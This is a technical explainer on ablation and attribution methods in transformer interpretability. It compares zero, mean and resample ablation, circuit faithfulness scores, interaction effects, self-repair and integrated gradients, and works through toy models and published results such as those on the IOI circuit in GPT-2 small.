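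Li and Janson define deletion as the loss of information specific to the current input. A component that writes the same vector on every input of a task carries no such information, even if later layers need that vector. Zeroing the component could ruin the behaviour, but under their definition, all of the harm would be spoofing, because a well-chosen constant could have prevented it. Whether that classification is right depends on whether the researcher wanted to count constant contributions.

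### Different ablations, different questions

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, argue that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. Their clearest case is a tiny transformer with weights compiled from a known program. At each position in a string, it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its attention heads has a connection from the input that it uses only to get the position of each token. Positions are the same for every string, so resampling the connection from another string changes nothing, and the connection appears unnecessary. Zeroing it destroys the position information, and the program fails.

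Both results are correct because the program needs the connection to run, but the connection plays no part in distinguishing one string from another. Earlier researchers had treated the zero-ablation circuit as the true one when testing search algorithms that relied on resampling, so the algorithms appeared to make mistakes. All three algorithms recovered the circuit perfectly when they were scored against the one found by resampling.

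For IOI, Miller and colleagues suggest zero-ablation if the researcher wants the circuit to include the mechanism that predicts a name will come next. Mean ablation over IOI prompts preserves that prediction and isolates the choice between the names. A component that detects the IOI format has a similar activation on every IOI prompt, so an average over those prompts keeps its signal, while an average over ordinary text would remove most of it.

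The relation between the two scores follows from adding and subtracting one term. If ā is the mean activation,

M(a) − M(0) = [M(a) − M(ā)] + [M(ā) − M(0)].

The first bracket is the mean-ablation score, and the second is the effect of then removing the constant part. Toy A's score of 1 on an active input is 0 + 1, so all of it comes from the constant part. The defence of zero-ablation and the objection to it are both about the second bracket. In the compiled transformer, this bracket measures work that the program depends on. In GPT-2 small, it may also include damage from putting the model in an unfamiliar state, and the arithmetic cannot separate the two.

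Running both zero-ablation and mean-ablation at least shows how much the constant part of a component's output matters. If the scores are similar, the constant part doesn't matter, and neither does the choice of ablation. A high zero-ablation score with a low mean-ablation score means the component either supplies something every input needs or breaks the model when it is missing. Telling these apart requires further checks, such as whether the same ablation also ruins unrelated tasks.

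Zero-ablation is also the right measure for someone who plans to prune the model, because setting a component's output to zero is equivalent to deleting it from the network. Li and Janson instead ask how well the model could have performed without the component's information. The optimal constant suits that question because it lets the rest of the network perform as well as it can with a constant in the component's place.

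### How much a faithfulness score can move

The ablation value is one of six choices that Miller and colleagues identify in tests of whole circuits. Researchers also choose how finely to divide the model, whether to ablate components or connections, which token positions to include, whether to remove clean activations or restore them, and whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it. No two of the seven earlier studies they compared made the same six choices.

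They then varied three of these choices for the published IOI circuit and scored its faithfulness by the logit difference:

faithfulness = 100% × (logit difference of the circuit) / (logit difference of the full model).

Wang and colleagues had obtained 87% using mean ablation of components at specific token positions, with means taken over prompts that contain three unrelated names. Ablating connections instead of components raised the score substantially. Resampling instead of using the mean lowered it, though the difference was statistically significant only for components. Ablating at every position also lowered it. Some combinations scored above 100%, meaning that the circuit gave the right name a larger margin over the wrong one than the full model did. Others scored below 0%, meaning that the circuit ranked the wrong name higher. Ablating connections at specific positions gave a median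 well above 100%, and Miller and colleagues consider this version the closest match to the original hypothesis.

These IOI tests compared mean and resample ablation and did not include zero-ablation. Even these two less disruptive methods gave different results, so avoiding zeros does not give a circuit one correct score.

Even the order of averaging and dividing affects the score. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts and then took the ratio, while taking the ratio for each prompt and then averaging gives much higher figures. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. The ratio of the averages is 98%, but the separate ratios are 75% and 1,000%, which average to 538%. Prompts on which the full model's logit difference is close to zero can dominate the second calculation, and Miller and colleagues found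 individual prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent. They recommend reporting the spread across prompts as well as the average, because a circuit can match the model on average while its logit differences are far too large on some prompts and far too small on others.

### Checks from 2026

Recent studies have tested whether conclusions still hold when the type of ablation changes, with mixed results. Li and Subramani built circuits for six tasks, including IOI, addition and multiple-choice science questions, in five language models of up to 4 billion parameters. They scored components in two ways, with EAP-IG, a variant of attribution patching that averages gradients along a path, and with relevance patching, which modifies the backward pass. For each of 1,000 examples, they selected the 10% of components with the highest scores. A task's circuit consisted of the components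 selected for at least half of the examples.

With zero-ablation, circuits made of heads and MLP layers were important but not specific to their tasks. Zeroing a task's own EAP-IG circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than zeroing another task's circuit. For circuits made of neurons, the difference was 29.4 points. The small difference for heads and MLP layers could arise because zeroing puts the model in an unfamiliar state, which would hurt its performance on every task. Li and Subramani therefore repeated the experiments with mean ablation, replacing each activation with its average at that token position over the corrupted inputs of the task they were testing.

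| EAP-IG circuits | Zero | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity, heads and MLP layers | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Necessity, neurons | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Specificity gap, heads and MLP layers | 0.7 points | 1.6 points |
| Specificity gap, neurons | 29.4 points | 36.1 points |

The conclusions held under both zero-ablation and mean ablation. Across 180 combinations of model, task and ablated circuit, the accuracy losses under the two ablations correlated at 0.97 for heads and MLP layers and 0.86 for neurons. The largest differences were in neuron circuits from relevance patching in the two Llama models, where necessity was 0.48 and 0.49 under zero-ablation but 0.39 and 0.36 under mean ablation.

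This agreement is much closer than Li and Janson's results for single components would suggest, but the two studies measured different things. Li and Subramani ablated sets of components and counted correct answers. That measure is coarse, because two ablations that both push accuracy close to its floor will agree even if they affect the model differently. Their check supports comparisons between large sets of components, but provides little evidence about whether zero and mean ablation would rank single heads in the same order.

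Zero-ablation did much worse in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026), a study of whether a model uses different circuits for rare and common words. The researchers extracted 75 circuits for copying a word from an earlier sequence, using words of different frequencies and five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The circuits differed in structure. To test whether the differences mattered, the researchers took the connections found for only one frequency group and added them to a core shared by all groups. If these connections were specialised, they should have helped their own group more than the others.

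When all other connections carried activations from corrupted inputs, accuracy was slightly higher for the connections' own group, by 0.016 to 0.029 (on a scale from 0 to 1). The difference was statistically significant in every model. With zero-ablation, it was at most 0.012. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the difference came from the resampling, not from specialised computation.

The zero-ablation evidence for this is weak. Testing a circuit meant zeroing between 71% and 95% of all connections, and accuracy fell below 0.4% in the three models with 410 million parameters or more. When accuracy is close to zero in every condition, no advantage can appear. In the smallest model, adding the group-specific connections reduced accuracy under zero-ablation. Only the model with 160 million parameters allowed a clear comparison, and its gain was 0.127 both for the connections' own group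 and for the others.

Mean ablation kept the models working, with circuit accuracies between 0.14 and 0.68, but the advantage was not significant in any of them. In the three biggest models, the estimated advantage was larger than under resampling, at about 0.07, 0.07 and 0.05. The estimates were also noisier, so the lack of significance does not show that the advantage disappeared. The broader finding, that the connections also help other groups, is safer. Other groups got 66% to 96% of the benefit that the connections gave their own group under mean ablation, and 81% to 97% under resampling.

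The search method also explains the collapse more simply than a general fault in zero-ablation would. The search algorithm chose which connections to drop by substituting activations from corrupted inputs, so it could drop any connection whose contribution was the same on the original and corrupted inputs. Zeroing those connections afterwards removes contributions that the circuit never had to supply during the search, as in the compiled transformer. The corrupted prompts differed from the originals only in the last 5 of 21 tokens, so substituting corrupted activations changed nothing at the first 16 positions. Mean ablation also removes the information about individual words at those positions, and zero-ablation removes the constant part as well. Accuracy was highest with corrupted activations, lower with mean ablation and lowest with zero-ablation.

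When Bayat Makou and colleagues kept every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit, instead of only the selected ones, the three larger models retained between 35% and 90% accuracy under zero-ablation. The damage therefore depends heavily on how much of the network a researcher zeroes at once. Zeroing one head in a large model leaves most of the residual stream unchanged, but if nine in ten connections are zeroed, later layers receive very little of their usual input, which normalisation then scales up to full size.

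Senthil Kumar avoids this by using corrupted activations throughout. *Circuit Condensation* trains small additions to a model so that it keeps a behaviour while using fewer and fewer connections. Every removed connection carries its value from a matched corrupted prompt. In Gemma-3-1B, three connections out of 3,537 were enough to continue a repeated pattern correctly 92.5% of the time. Three connections cannot run a language model alone, so the corrupted activations must supply all the general processing. Senthil Kumar notes that the number of connections depends on this choice of ablation, but does not report counts for zeros or means.

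Corrupted activations have their own form of spoofing, because they can carry evidence for a wrong answer. With every connection removed, accuracy on IOI was between 0.485 and 0.555 across eight models, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing between two names. On the task of choosing a singular or plural verb, it was between 0.15 and 0.375, well below guessing. The corrupted IOI prompts contain a third name and favour neither of the original two, but the corrupted verb prompts change the number of the subject, so a model that reads only their activations favours the wrong verb. On that task, the fall in accuracy after removing a connection combines the loss of the right information with the effect of added evidence for the opposite answer. Zeroing would add no such evidence, though it might do more damage of other kinds.

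## Why do the effects of separate components not add up?

Toy B, with the metric min(1, a + b), illustrates redundancy. Either component is enough, so each scores 0 when zeroed alone, but zeroing both lowers the metric by 1. Toy C, with the metric a × b, illustrates synergy, where the output depends on having both components. Zeroing either one lowers the metric from 1 to 0, so each scores 1, but zeroing both also lowers it by 1. The sum of the separate effects therefore understates the joint effect of redundant components and overstates that of synergistic ones. Two heads in a chain, where one acts only through the other, behave like toy C.

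### What a single patch measures

Vaidyanathan and colleagues use causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that divides a cause's total effect among the routes it takes, to explain why the separate effects don't add up. When a noising patch corrupts one component, clean information can still flow around it through the residual stream and other heads in the same layer. They call these routes the bypass. How much the patch changes the output can depend on what the bypass carries.

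Four runs separate the two influences. Let Y(component, bypass) be the metric when each of them is in its clean or corrupted state. Then

interaction = Y(clean, clean) − Y(clean, corrupted) − Y(corrupted, clean) + Y(corrupted, corrupted).

The pure indirect effect is the gain from giving the component its clean activation while the bypass stays corrupted:

pure effect = Y(clean, corrupted) − Y(corrupted, corrupted).

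The two add up to Y(clean, clean) − Y(corrupted, clean), which noising measures. Denoising measures only the pure effect. The table applies this to component a in both toys, with b as its bypass.

| | Toy B (either suffices) | Toy C (both needed) |
|---|---|---|
| Y(clean, clean) | 1 | 1 |
| Y(clean, corrupted) | 1 | 0 |
| Y(corrupted, clean) | 1 | 0 |
| Y(corrupted, corrupted) | 0 | 0 |
| Pure effect | 1 | 0 |
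| Interaction with the bypass | −1 | +1 |
| Effect measured by noising | 0 | 1 |

The sign of the interaction depends on how it is calculated. Toy B's interaction is −1 here because the clean bypass reduces what component a contributes. When researchers ablate a and b together and subtract the two single effects, the same redundancy gives +1. Vaidyanathan and colleagues use the first convention for a component and its bypass, and the second for a set of ablated components. In the rest of this section, "cross-interaction" means the second quantity.

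In Toy C, the pure effect is 0 for a component that the output requires, so despite its name, the pure effect does not measure a component's real importance. Vaidyanathan and colleagues treat the interaction as a diagnostic, because a large interaction means that a component's score holds only for one state of the rest of the network. They do not recommend subtracting it.

### When the interaction vanishes

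If the metric is a smooth function of the residual stream, the interaction equals

δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B,

where δ_M is the change in the component's output between the two inputs, δ_B is the change in the bypass, and H̄ is the Hessian averaged over the region between the four runs. This has the same form as the cross term for two components in the expansion by Zhang and Wang, with the bypass in place of the second component.

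According to the formula, the interaction is zero if either the component or the bypass doesn't change between the inputs. It is also zero if their effects on the metric add over the region, as they do when everything downstream is linear there. Compiled test transformers mostly meet this second condition. In trained models, the interaction should be small when the clean and corrupted prompts are very similar, because both changes are then small.

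To test this, Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked the heads of several models by noising and by denoising, then compared the rankings. The table gives the rank correlations for GPT-2 small.

| Task | Difference between the prompts | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | One word, singular or plural | 0.996 |
| IOI | The two names swapped | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | A gendered word | 0.603 |
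| Greater-Than | The year | 0.513 |
| IOI | Three unrelated names | 0.509 |

Agreement was lower in larger models, falling to 0.15 for IOI with unrelated names in GPT-2 medium and 0.10 for Greater-Than in GPT-2 XL. At 0.15, a researcher who knows which heads are necessary for the behaviour can infer almost nothing about which heads can restore it.

Choosing very similar prompts can help, but it can also hide part of the mechanism. When the names are swapped, noising ranks all four of the IOI circuit's induction heads outside the top 26, whereas with unrelated names it ranks one of them, L5H5, second. The swapped prompt still contains a repeated name, so noising the heads that help detect the repetition changes little.

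### Two rankings of the same circuit

Comparing each ranking with the IOI circuit shows which heads it misses. According to Wang and colleagues, name mover heads copy the answer, "Mary", to the output. Previous token, duplicate token and induction heads detect that "John" occurs twice, and S-inhibition heads (S for subject) pass this on so that the name movers do not copy "John". Negative name movers lower the score of the correct name. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the heads over 1,000 prompt pairs, in which the corrupted prompt had three unrelated names.

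| Head | Role | Pure effect | Interaction | Measured by noising | Rank by pure effect | Rank by noising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 | 133 | 1 |
| L5H5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 | 19 | 2 |
| L4H11 | Previous token | 0.001 | 0.451 | 0.451 | 62 | 7 |
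| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 | 144 | 144 |

The name movers behave like toy B. Putting L9H9's clean output into a corrupted run raises the logit difference by 2.575, but taking it out of a clean run lowers the difference by only 0.294. Noising even gives L9H6 a negative score, so a ranking by noising would place one of the circuit's main heads among the most harmful in the model.

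The heads that detect the repetition behave like toy C. Restoring one of them in a corrupted run has almost no effect, because the prompt has no repeated name and the other heads in the pathway don't carry the signal either. The entire effect of L4H11, the head that attribution patching badly underestimated, comes from interaction with other components, so denoising would have missed it too, even with exact measurements.

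These are averages, and the effects vary widely from prompt to prompt. For 22 of the circuit's 26 heads, the standard deviation of the pure effect across prompts is larger than the average effect.

### Removing more can cost less

Interactions also affect tests of whole circuits. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated the 26 heads in the IOI circuit, the 118 heads outside it, and all 144 together, each time replacing their activations with those from prompts with unrelated names.

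| Heads ablated | Fall in the logit difference |
|---|---|
| 26 circuit heads | 4.75 |
| 118 other heads | 1.44 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 |

If the effects added up, ablating all the heads would lower the logit difference by 6.19. Instead, it lowers the logit difference by less than ablating the circuit alone does. This holds on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs, so a few strange prompts can't explain it. The other 118 heads contribute 1.44 to the logit difference while the circuit is intact, but once the circuit is gone, removing them raises the logit difference by 1.08, which means they now support the wrong answer.

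A faithfulness score therefore can't establish what the heads outside the circuit do after researchers remove part of the circuit, as they often do to test an explanation. The fall of 1.44 measures only how much the model loses when those heads stop working and the circuit continues.

Ablating components in pairs can locate some of the interactions. Ablating L8H6 alone lowers the logit difference by 1.214, and ablating L5H5 alone lowers it by 1.082. Their cross-interaction is −0.503, so ablating both lowers it by 1.79 rather than 2.30, the sum of the single effects. All 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head with a head that helps detect the repetition have negative cross-interactions, as expected when heads act in a chain.

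The early MLP layers of GPT-2 small are partially redundant on Greater-Than. Ablating layer 1 lowers the metric by 0.374 and ablating layer 2 lowers it by 0.517, but ablating both lowers it by 1.107. This is 0.216 more than the sum of the separate effects, and the excess is the cross-interaction. The redundancy is much milder than in toy B, because each layer has a visible effect by itself.

But a positive cross-interaction does not always mean redundancy. L8H6 also has one with the negative name mover L10H7, at +0.630. Ablating L10H7 normally raises the logit difference by 1.25, but without L8H6 it raises it by only 0.62. This is because L10H7 does less harm when the signal from L8H6 is missing, not because the two heads replace each other. A researcher therefore has to know the signs of the separate effects, and preferably what the heads do, before interpreting the interaction.

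### Self-repair and the Hydra effect

In toy B, removing one component does not change the other's output. In a transformer, removing a component can change the outputs of later components, which is called self-repair when the change restores part of the behaviour.

Wang and colleagues found an early example in the IOI circuit. When they knocked out the three name movers, other heads in the late layers compensated for much of the loss. They labelled eight of these heads backup name movers, using a cut-off they called arbitrary, but only four behaved much like the original name movers. They suspected that GPT-2 small had developed backup heads because it was trained with dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training.

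McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout. Self-repair therefore does not require dropout, though dropout could still contribute to it in GPT-2.

They compared two measures of a layer's importance on 1,209 factual prompts. The direct effect is what the layer's output adds to the logit of the leading token through the residual stream, with all other layers held fixed. The total effect is how far that logit falls when they ablate the layer and let later layers respond. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although it ought to be at least as large because an ablation also deprives later layers of information they use.

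To find out why, McGrath and colleagues measured every later layer's direct effect before and after each ablation. After they ablated one attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more, and late MLP layers that normally lower the leading token's logit lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. If a layer there directly contributed 10 to the logit, ablating it would lower the logit by only about 3.

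Attention layers provided more of the compensation when researchers ablated early layers. When they ablated layer 23 of 32, almost all of it came from MLP layers that suppressed the leading token less than before the ablation. At that layer, a linear fit between the direct effect and the compensation explained 92% of the variance. Much of the apparent repair was therefore a reduction in existing suppression, roughly proportional to the effect the researchers had removed.

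### Finding backups by removing what they back up

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured the resulting interaction in GPT-2 small by zeroing the heads on the indirect object identification (IOI) task. The intact model's logit difference on their prompts was 2.57.

| Heads zeroed | Sum of single effects | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backup heads | 0.37 | 0.30 |
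| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Zeroing either group alone has little effect, and that effect is close to the sum of its heads' separate effects. Zeroing both groups together has a larger effect than the sum. The effects roughly added up for random sets of eleven heads, so the excess is not a general result of zeroing that many heads.

Zeroing the name movers removes a direct contribution of 2.52. The direct contribution of the eight backups then rises from 0.57 to 1.68, a gain of 1.11, and that of the remaining 133 heads rises from −0.77 to +0.39, a gain of 1.17. So about half of the repair comes from heads that are not documented backups and that, taken together, worked against the right answer before the ablation.

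Any score computed for one component at a time in the intact model can miss a backup. Gong and colleagues prove this with a small construction, and we can also show it with toy B by adding a component whose activation is also 1 but which has no connection to the output. In the intact network, this component has the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect as b, so no formula based on those quantities can distinguish the two. If we zero a first, zeroing b lowers the metric from 1 to 0, while zeroing the disconnected component still has no effect.

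Conditional co-ablation applies this test to every candidate. The researcher supplies a primary set S, such as the three name movers, and calculates for each other head u

score(u) = size of u's effect with S removed − size of u's effect with S intact.

The size is the squared change in all the logits, weighted by the model's original probabilities, so the method needs no labelled answer. The subtraction removes the importance a head already had. The remainder reflects interactions of every order between u and the heads in S, but the method does not measure them separately.

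The score ranked a documented backup head above another head 94% of the time (an AUC of 0.941), compared with 66.5% for the best method that used only the intact model. This result depended on removing the name movers. Sixteen other sets of three heads, chosen to match the name movers in depth and in the damage their removal caused, gave an average of about 40%. Holding the normalisation scales fixed raised the figure to 98%, so normalisation did not create the result.

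However, on average only four of the ranking's top eight heads were documented backups. Some of the others may be real backups that Wang and colleagues left out. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and prevented the top eight heads from changing their outputs, the logit difference fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 when they did the same with the eight documented backups.

Evidence from other behaviours is weaker. Across four sets of heads with different roles, the average rank correlation between a head's score and the repair it carried was only 0.12. In eight other models, the method always found more important heads than random selection did. Its average gain over random selection was 6.70 times, slightly less than the 6.86 times achieved by the corrected attribution patching of Kramár and colleagues, which uses only the intact model. So far, the method has shown a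 clear advantage only in the circuit where researchers already knew the backups.

### Is it repair at all?

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that later components already oppose a signal in the intact model, and that removing the signal stops this opposition rather than making other components take over. In their summary of the earlier work they build on, McDougall and colleagues found a head in GPT-2 small that suppresses whatever token the model is about to predict, and Rushing and Nanda traced part of self-repair to normalisation and part to neurons that stop opposing an ablated head. Rushing and Nanda concluded that a single mechanism was unlikely to explain self-repair.

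An ordinary ablation compares only two states, so it cannot distinguish a component that switches on from one that responds in proportion. Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the strength of the intervention. They used pairs of true and false statements that differ only in the claimed fact, and asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether each statement was true. In each model they identified one or two core neurons that carried slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. If a core neuron has activation a on one statement and a′ on its partner, with midpoint m, they set it to

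m + λ(a − a′)/2.

The dose λ is +1 for the normal activation, 0 when the neuron carries no information about truth, and −1 when it has the value from the opposite statement. At each dose they measured how much a later neuron or other direction supported the right verdict, by replacing its activation with the one from the partner statement under the matching intervention. They claim that this contribution follows a straight line:

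contribution = own + γλ.

The slope γ is a property of the intact model and doesn't change after the ablation. When it is negative, the later component counteracts changes in the core's signal. For one neuron in layer 38 of Gemma-2-9B, the fitted line for true statements has an own term of −0.33 and a slope of −0.73. The neuron contributes −1.06 in the intact model, −0.33 when the core's truth signal is removed, and +0.40 when the signal is reversed. It follows the same line in all three cases, although comparing only the first and last values would suggest that it had begun to compensate for the intervention.

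The dose scale also shows why ordinary ablations can be hard to compare. Suppose a core neuron's activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. Zero-ablation then gives a dose of −2, which removes the true statement's signal and also pushes the activation past its value on the false one. If the activations were 3 and −3, zero would be the neutral dose. Mean ablation was close to neutral on average, though not for every pair.

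Of the 81 directions that the core could influence, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at doses of +1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at +½ and −½ with a median error of 9% of each direction's range. The slopes were partly predictable from the weights alone, as directions whose input weights aligned more closely with the core's output tended to have steeper slopes (rank correlation 0.73). On IOI, seven of the ten later heads that the intervention could reach responded linearly, all with negative slopes.

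This is good evidence that the response is gradual, but weaker evidence that it is strictly linear. The extra doses lie between the fitted ones, where any smooth curve would fit well, and a quadratic curve fitted them better than a straight line. Beyond a dose of −1 the response levelled off. Most of the evidence comes from one task and from directions the researchers selected because their output weights favoured or suppressed words about truth and falsity.

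Ordinary redundancy also satisfies the law, so a straight line with a negative slope is not enough to show opposition. In toy B, component b contributes min(1, a + 1) − min(1, a) = 1 − a, which is exactly linear in a. But b never opposes anything. It contributes 0 when a is 1 and more as a falls. Evidence for standing opposition has to come from contributions that are negative in the intact model, as they were for the Gemma neuron and for the example that Ahmad and colleagues chose from each of the other three models.

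Both patterns seem to occur on IOI. Among the documented backups, L11H2 and L10H2 had the steepest slopes in the dose experiments and the largest cross-interactions with the name movers in the measurements by Vaidyanathan and colleagues. L11H2 fits the counterweight account well, since its effect was −0.36 in the intact model and +0.24 after the name movers were ablated. L10H2 looks more like a backup, since its effect was already slightly positive at +0.05 and rose to +0.31. Three other documented backups, L10H10, L10H1 and L9H0, barely responded to the loss of the name movers. L10H7 had by far the steepest slope of any head, but Wang and colleagues had labelled it a negative name mover, not a backup.

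Gong and colleagues also scaled down the name movers' outputs in four equal steps and measured how much the logit difference depended on each backup head. The average dependence rose in nearly equal increments, from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. This is consistent with a proportional response, although an average over many heads and prompts could look smooth even if individual heads switched on at different points.

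McGrath and colleagues raised the puzzle of why a network would use parameters to protect against ablations that never occur in normal use, which would seem wasteful. The counterweight account, if it is right, removes this puzzle because a counterweight is active all the time. Single-component scores still would not be additive, since each component's score would include the opposition that its removal releases.

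### Remedies and their cost

The remedy that takes the least compute is to patch every component in both directions. The difference between the noising and denoising scores is the interaction with the bypass, so toy B's scores of 0 and 1 show that component a interacts with something. To find out what, a researcher has to ablate components together.

Joint ablation takes one more run when the researcher already suspects a particular group. Searching for groups can take far more, because GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and 487,344 triples, and a set of 26 heads has more than 67 million possible interactions. Conditional ablation avoids this search by fixing one group, the primary set, and testing each remaining head against it. It needs two runs for each candidate and two shared ones, or 284 for the 141 heads that remain when the primary set is the three name movers. With 48 prompts,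 this took Gong and colleagues about six seconds on GPT-2 small and six minutes on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The researcher still has to choose the primary set, and adding four irrelevant heads to the three name movers lowered the AUC from 0.94 to 0.74.

Shapley values, an idea from game theory, divide the joint effect among the components without requiring a primary set. If components are removed one after another without being restored, a component's Shapley value is the fall in the metric when it is removed, averaged over all possible orders. Ghorbani and Zou applied this to neurons in Neuron Shapley, which Gong and colleagues describe as averaging a component's effect over many combinations of the others. In toy B, removing the first component lowers the metric by 0 and removing the second lowers it by 1, whichever order is used. Each component therefore receives 0.5, so neither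 looks useless and the scores add up to the joint effect.

| Remedy | Runs per input for the heads of GPT-2 small | Result on toy B |
|---|---|---|
| Patching in both directions | 290 | 0 and 1 for each component |
| Ablating every pair | 10,296, plus the single ablations | 1 for the pair |
| Conditional ablation, given three heads | 284 | b's effect rises from 0 to 1 once a is gone |
| Shapley values from 1,000 random orders | About 144,000 | 0.5 for each component |

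An exact calculation for 144 heads would require about 2 × 10⁴³ combinations, so researchers have to sample the orders. In toy C, the first removal has an effect of 1 and the second has an effect of 0, so each component again receives 0.5. Because of this averaging, Shapley values don't distinguish two components that can replace each other from two that are both indispensable. They also depend heavily on measurements of damaged networks, because on average half of the other components are already missing when one is removed.

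## How do integrated gradients assign credit inside a network?

Like Shapley values, integrated gradients can divide a joint effect among components. The method follows one path between two states of the network instead of averaging over many orders in which the components could be removed, so it needs far fewer runs.

Sundararajan and colleagues defined it for a network's inputs. Let F be the output, x the input and x′ the baseline, such as an all-black image or word vectors filled with zeros. The score for input feature i is

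IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

As α rises from 0 to 1, the point x′ + α(x − x′) moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input, with all the features changing together. The integral averages the output's slope with respect to feature i along this line, and the factor in front multiplies that average by the change in that feature. Attribution patching has the same form but uses the slope at one end of the line.

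In toy A, the metric is min(1, 2a) and the activation moves from 0 to 1. The slope is 2 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the average slope and the score are both 1. This score equals the true effect, whereas attribution patching at the clean point gave 0.

### What the axioms guarantee

Sundararajan and colleagues justified the method with axioms, properties that any way of assigning credit should have. They relied on axioms because they could not think of an experiment that would distinguish a faulty attribution method from a misbehaving model or from the side effects of unnatural test inputs.

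Sensitivity requires that if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and give different outputs, that feature gets a nonzero score. The clean gradient violates this in toy A.

An attribution method is implementation invariant if it gives input features the same scores in any two networks that have the same output for every input. Gradients have this property because the chain rule gives the same derivative however a network divides the computation into steps. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, two earlier methods, replace gradients with ratios of finite changes and pass these back through the layers. The chain rule does not generally hold for these ratios, so the two methods can give different scores for networks that compute the same function.

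This axiom offers less protection inside a network, where a component is part of the implementation. Rewriting the layers after a component leaves its score unchanged, but rewriting the component itself may change it. If we replace toy A's activation with b = a − 0.5, as in the discussion of zero-ablation, the path from the baseline b = 0 to the clean value b = 0.5 stays on the flat part of the curve, and the score falls from 1 to 0. A baseline taken from a corrupted input avoids this problem because it shifts with the activation.

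Completeness, which requires the scores to add up to F(x) − F(x′), holds because, along the path,

dF/dα = Σᵢ (xᵢ − xᵢ′) ∂F/∂xᵢ.

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 shows that the total change in the output equals the sum of the scores. Sensitivity follows because, if only one feature differs from the baseline, the others don't change, so they score zero and that feature receives the whole change in the output.

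Completeness fixes the sum of the scores but not how it is divided among components. In toy B, where the metric is min(1, a + b), if we move a from 0 to 1 before moving b, a gets a score of 1 and b gets 0, which still satisfies completeness. On the straight line, each gets 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single path that always gives equal scores to two features with interchangeable roles and equal values. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) notes that later papers found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and proves uniqueness from other sets of axioms. All these results depend on accepting the axioms, and none shows that a component's score predicts the effect of removing it.

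### Replacing the integral with a sum

In practice, researchers take the gradient at m evenly spaced points and average:

IGᵢ(x) ≈ (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × (1/m) Σₖ₌₁ᵐ ∂F(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))/∂xᵢ.

With m = 1, the only point is the input itself, and the formula becomes attribution patching. With five steps on toy A, the slopes at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 are 2, 2, 0, 0 and 0, so the score is 0.8, an error of 20%. For any odd number of steps m, the error on this toy is 1/m, so 21 steps bring it below 5%.

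Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to come within 5% of the integral, although a strongly non-linear translation model needed 100 to 1,000. Researchers can use completeness to check the approximation. They add up the scores, compare the sum with the difference between the two outputs, and use more steps if the values don't match. The check can miss errors that cancel, such as when one feature's score is too high and another's is too low.

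### Moving one component

Inside a network, a researcher has to choose what moves along the path. The simplest choice is to run the model on the clean input and move one component's activation from its baseline value a′ to its clean value a, while later layers recompute. With M(a) as the metric, completeness then gives

score = (a − a′) × ∫₀¹ M′(a′ + α(a − a′)) dα = M(a) − M(a′).

The right-hand side is the effect of zero ablation if the baseline is zero, mean ablation if the baseline is the mean, and activation patching if the baseline comes from a corrupted input. In toy B, a and b therefore still score 0 each. Averaging the gradient removes the straight-line assumption but not the additivity assumption.

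*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) used this version to predict the effects of mean-ablating ten components of a two-layer transformer that tracks nested brackets. Across five training runs, the correlation between attribution patching's predictions and the measured effects ranged from −0.63 to 0.59, and it was negative in three. The correlation for integrated gradients with 32 steps was above 0.9995 in every run. For the six blocks of Pythia-70M, the correlation was 0.05 for attribution patching and 0.98 for integrated gradients.

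McCann points out that the prediction and the measurement are mathematically identical, so the near-perfect correlations show only that 32 steps are enough, not that the method found anything about the model. The poor result for attribution patching is more informative. The metric was the training loss, and McCann attributes the poor result to its gradients, which are small and noisy when a model is near the end of training.

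McCann recommends integrated gradients as the default for predicting patch effects in fully trained models. For a single component, though, running the ablation gives the exact effect in one forward pass, while predicting it with integrated gradients takes 32 forward and 32 backward passes.

### Moving a layer together

Moving all of a layer's components from their baselines to their clean values together gives different scores, which add up to the effect of ablating the whole layer. Each component of toy B gets 0.5. Each component of toy C, where the metric is a × b, also gets 0.5, because the slope with respect to it rises steadily from 0 to 1 along the path. As with Shapley values, the equal split doesn't distinguish redundancy from synergy.

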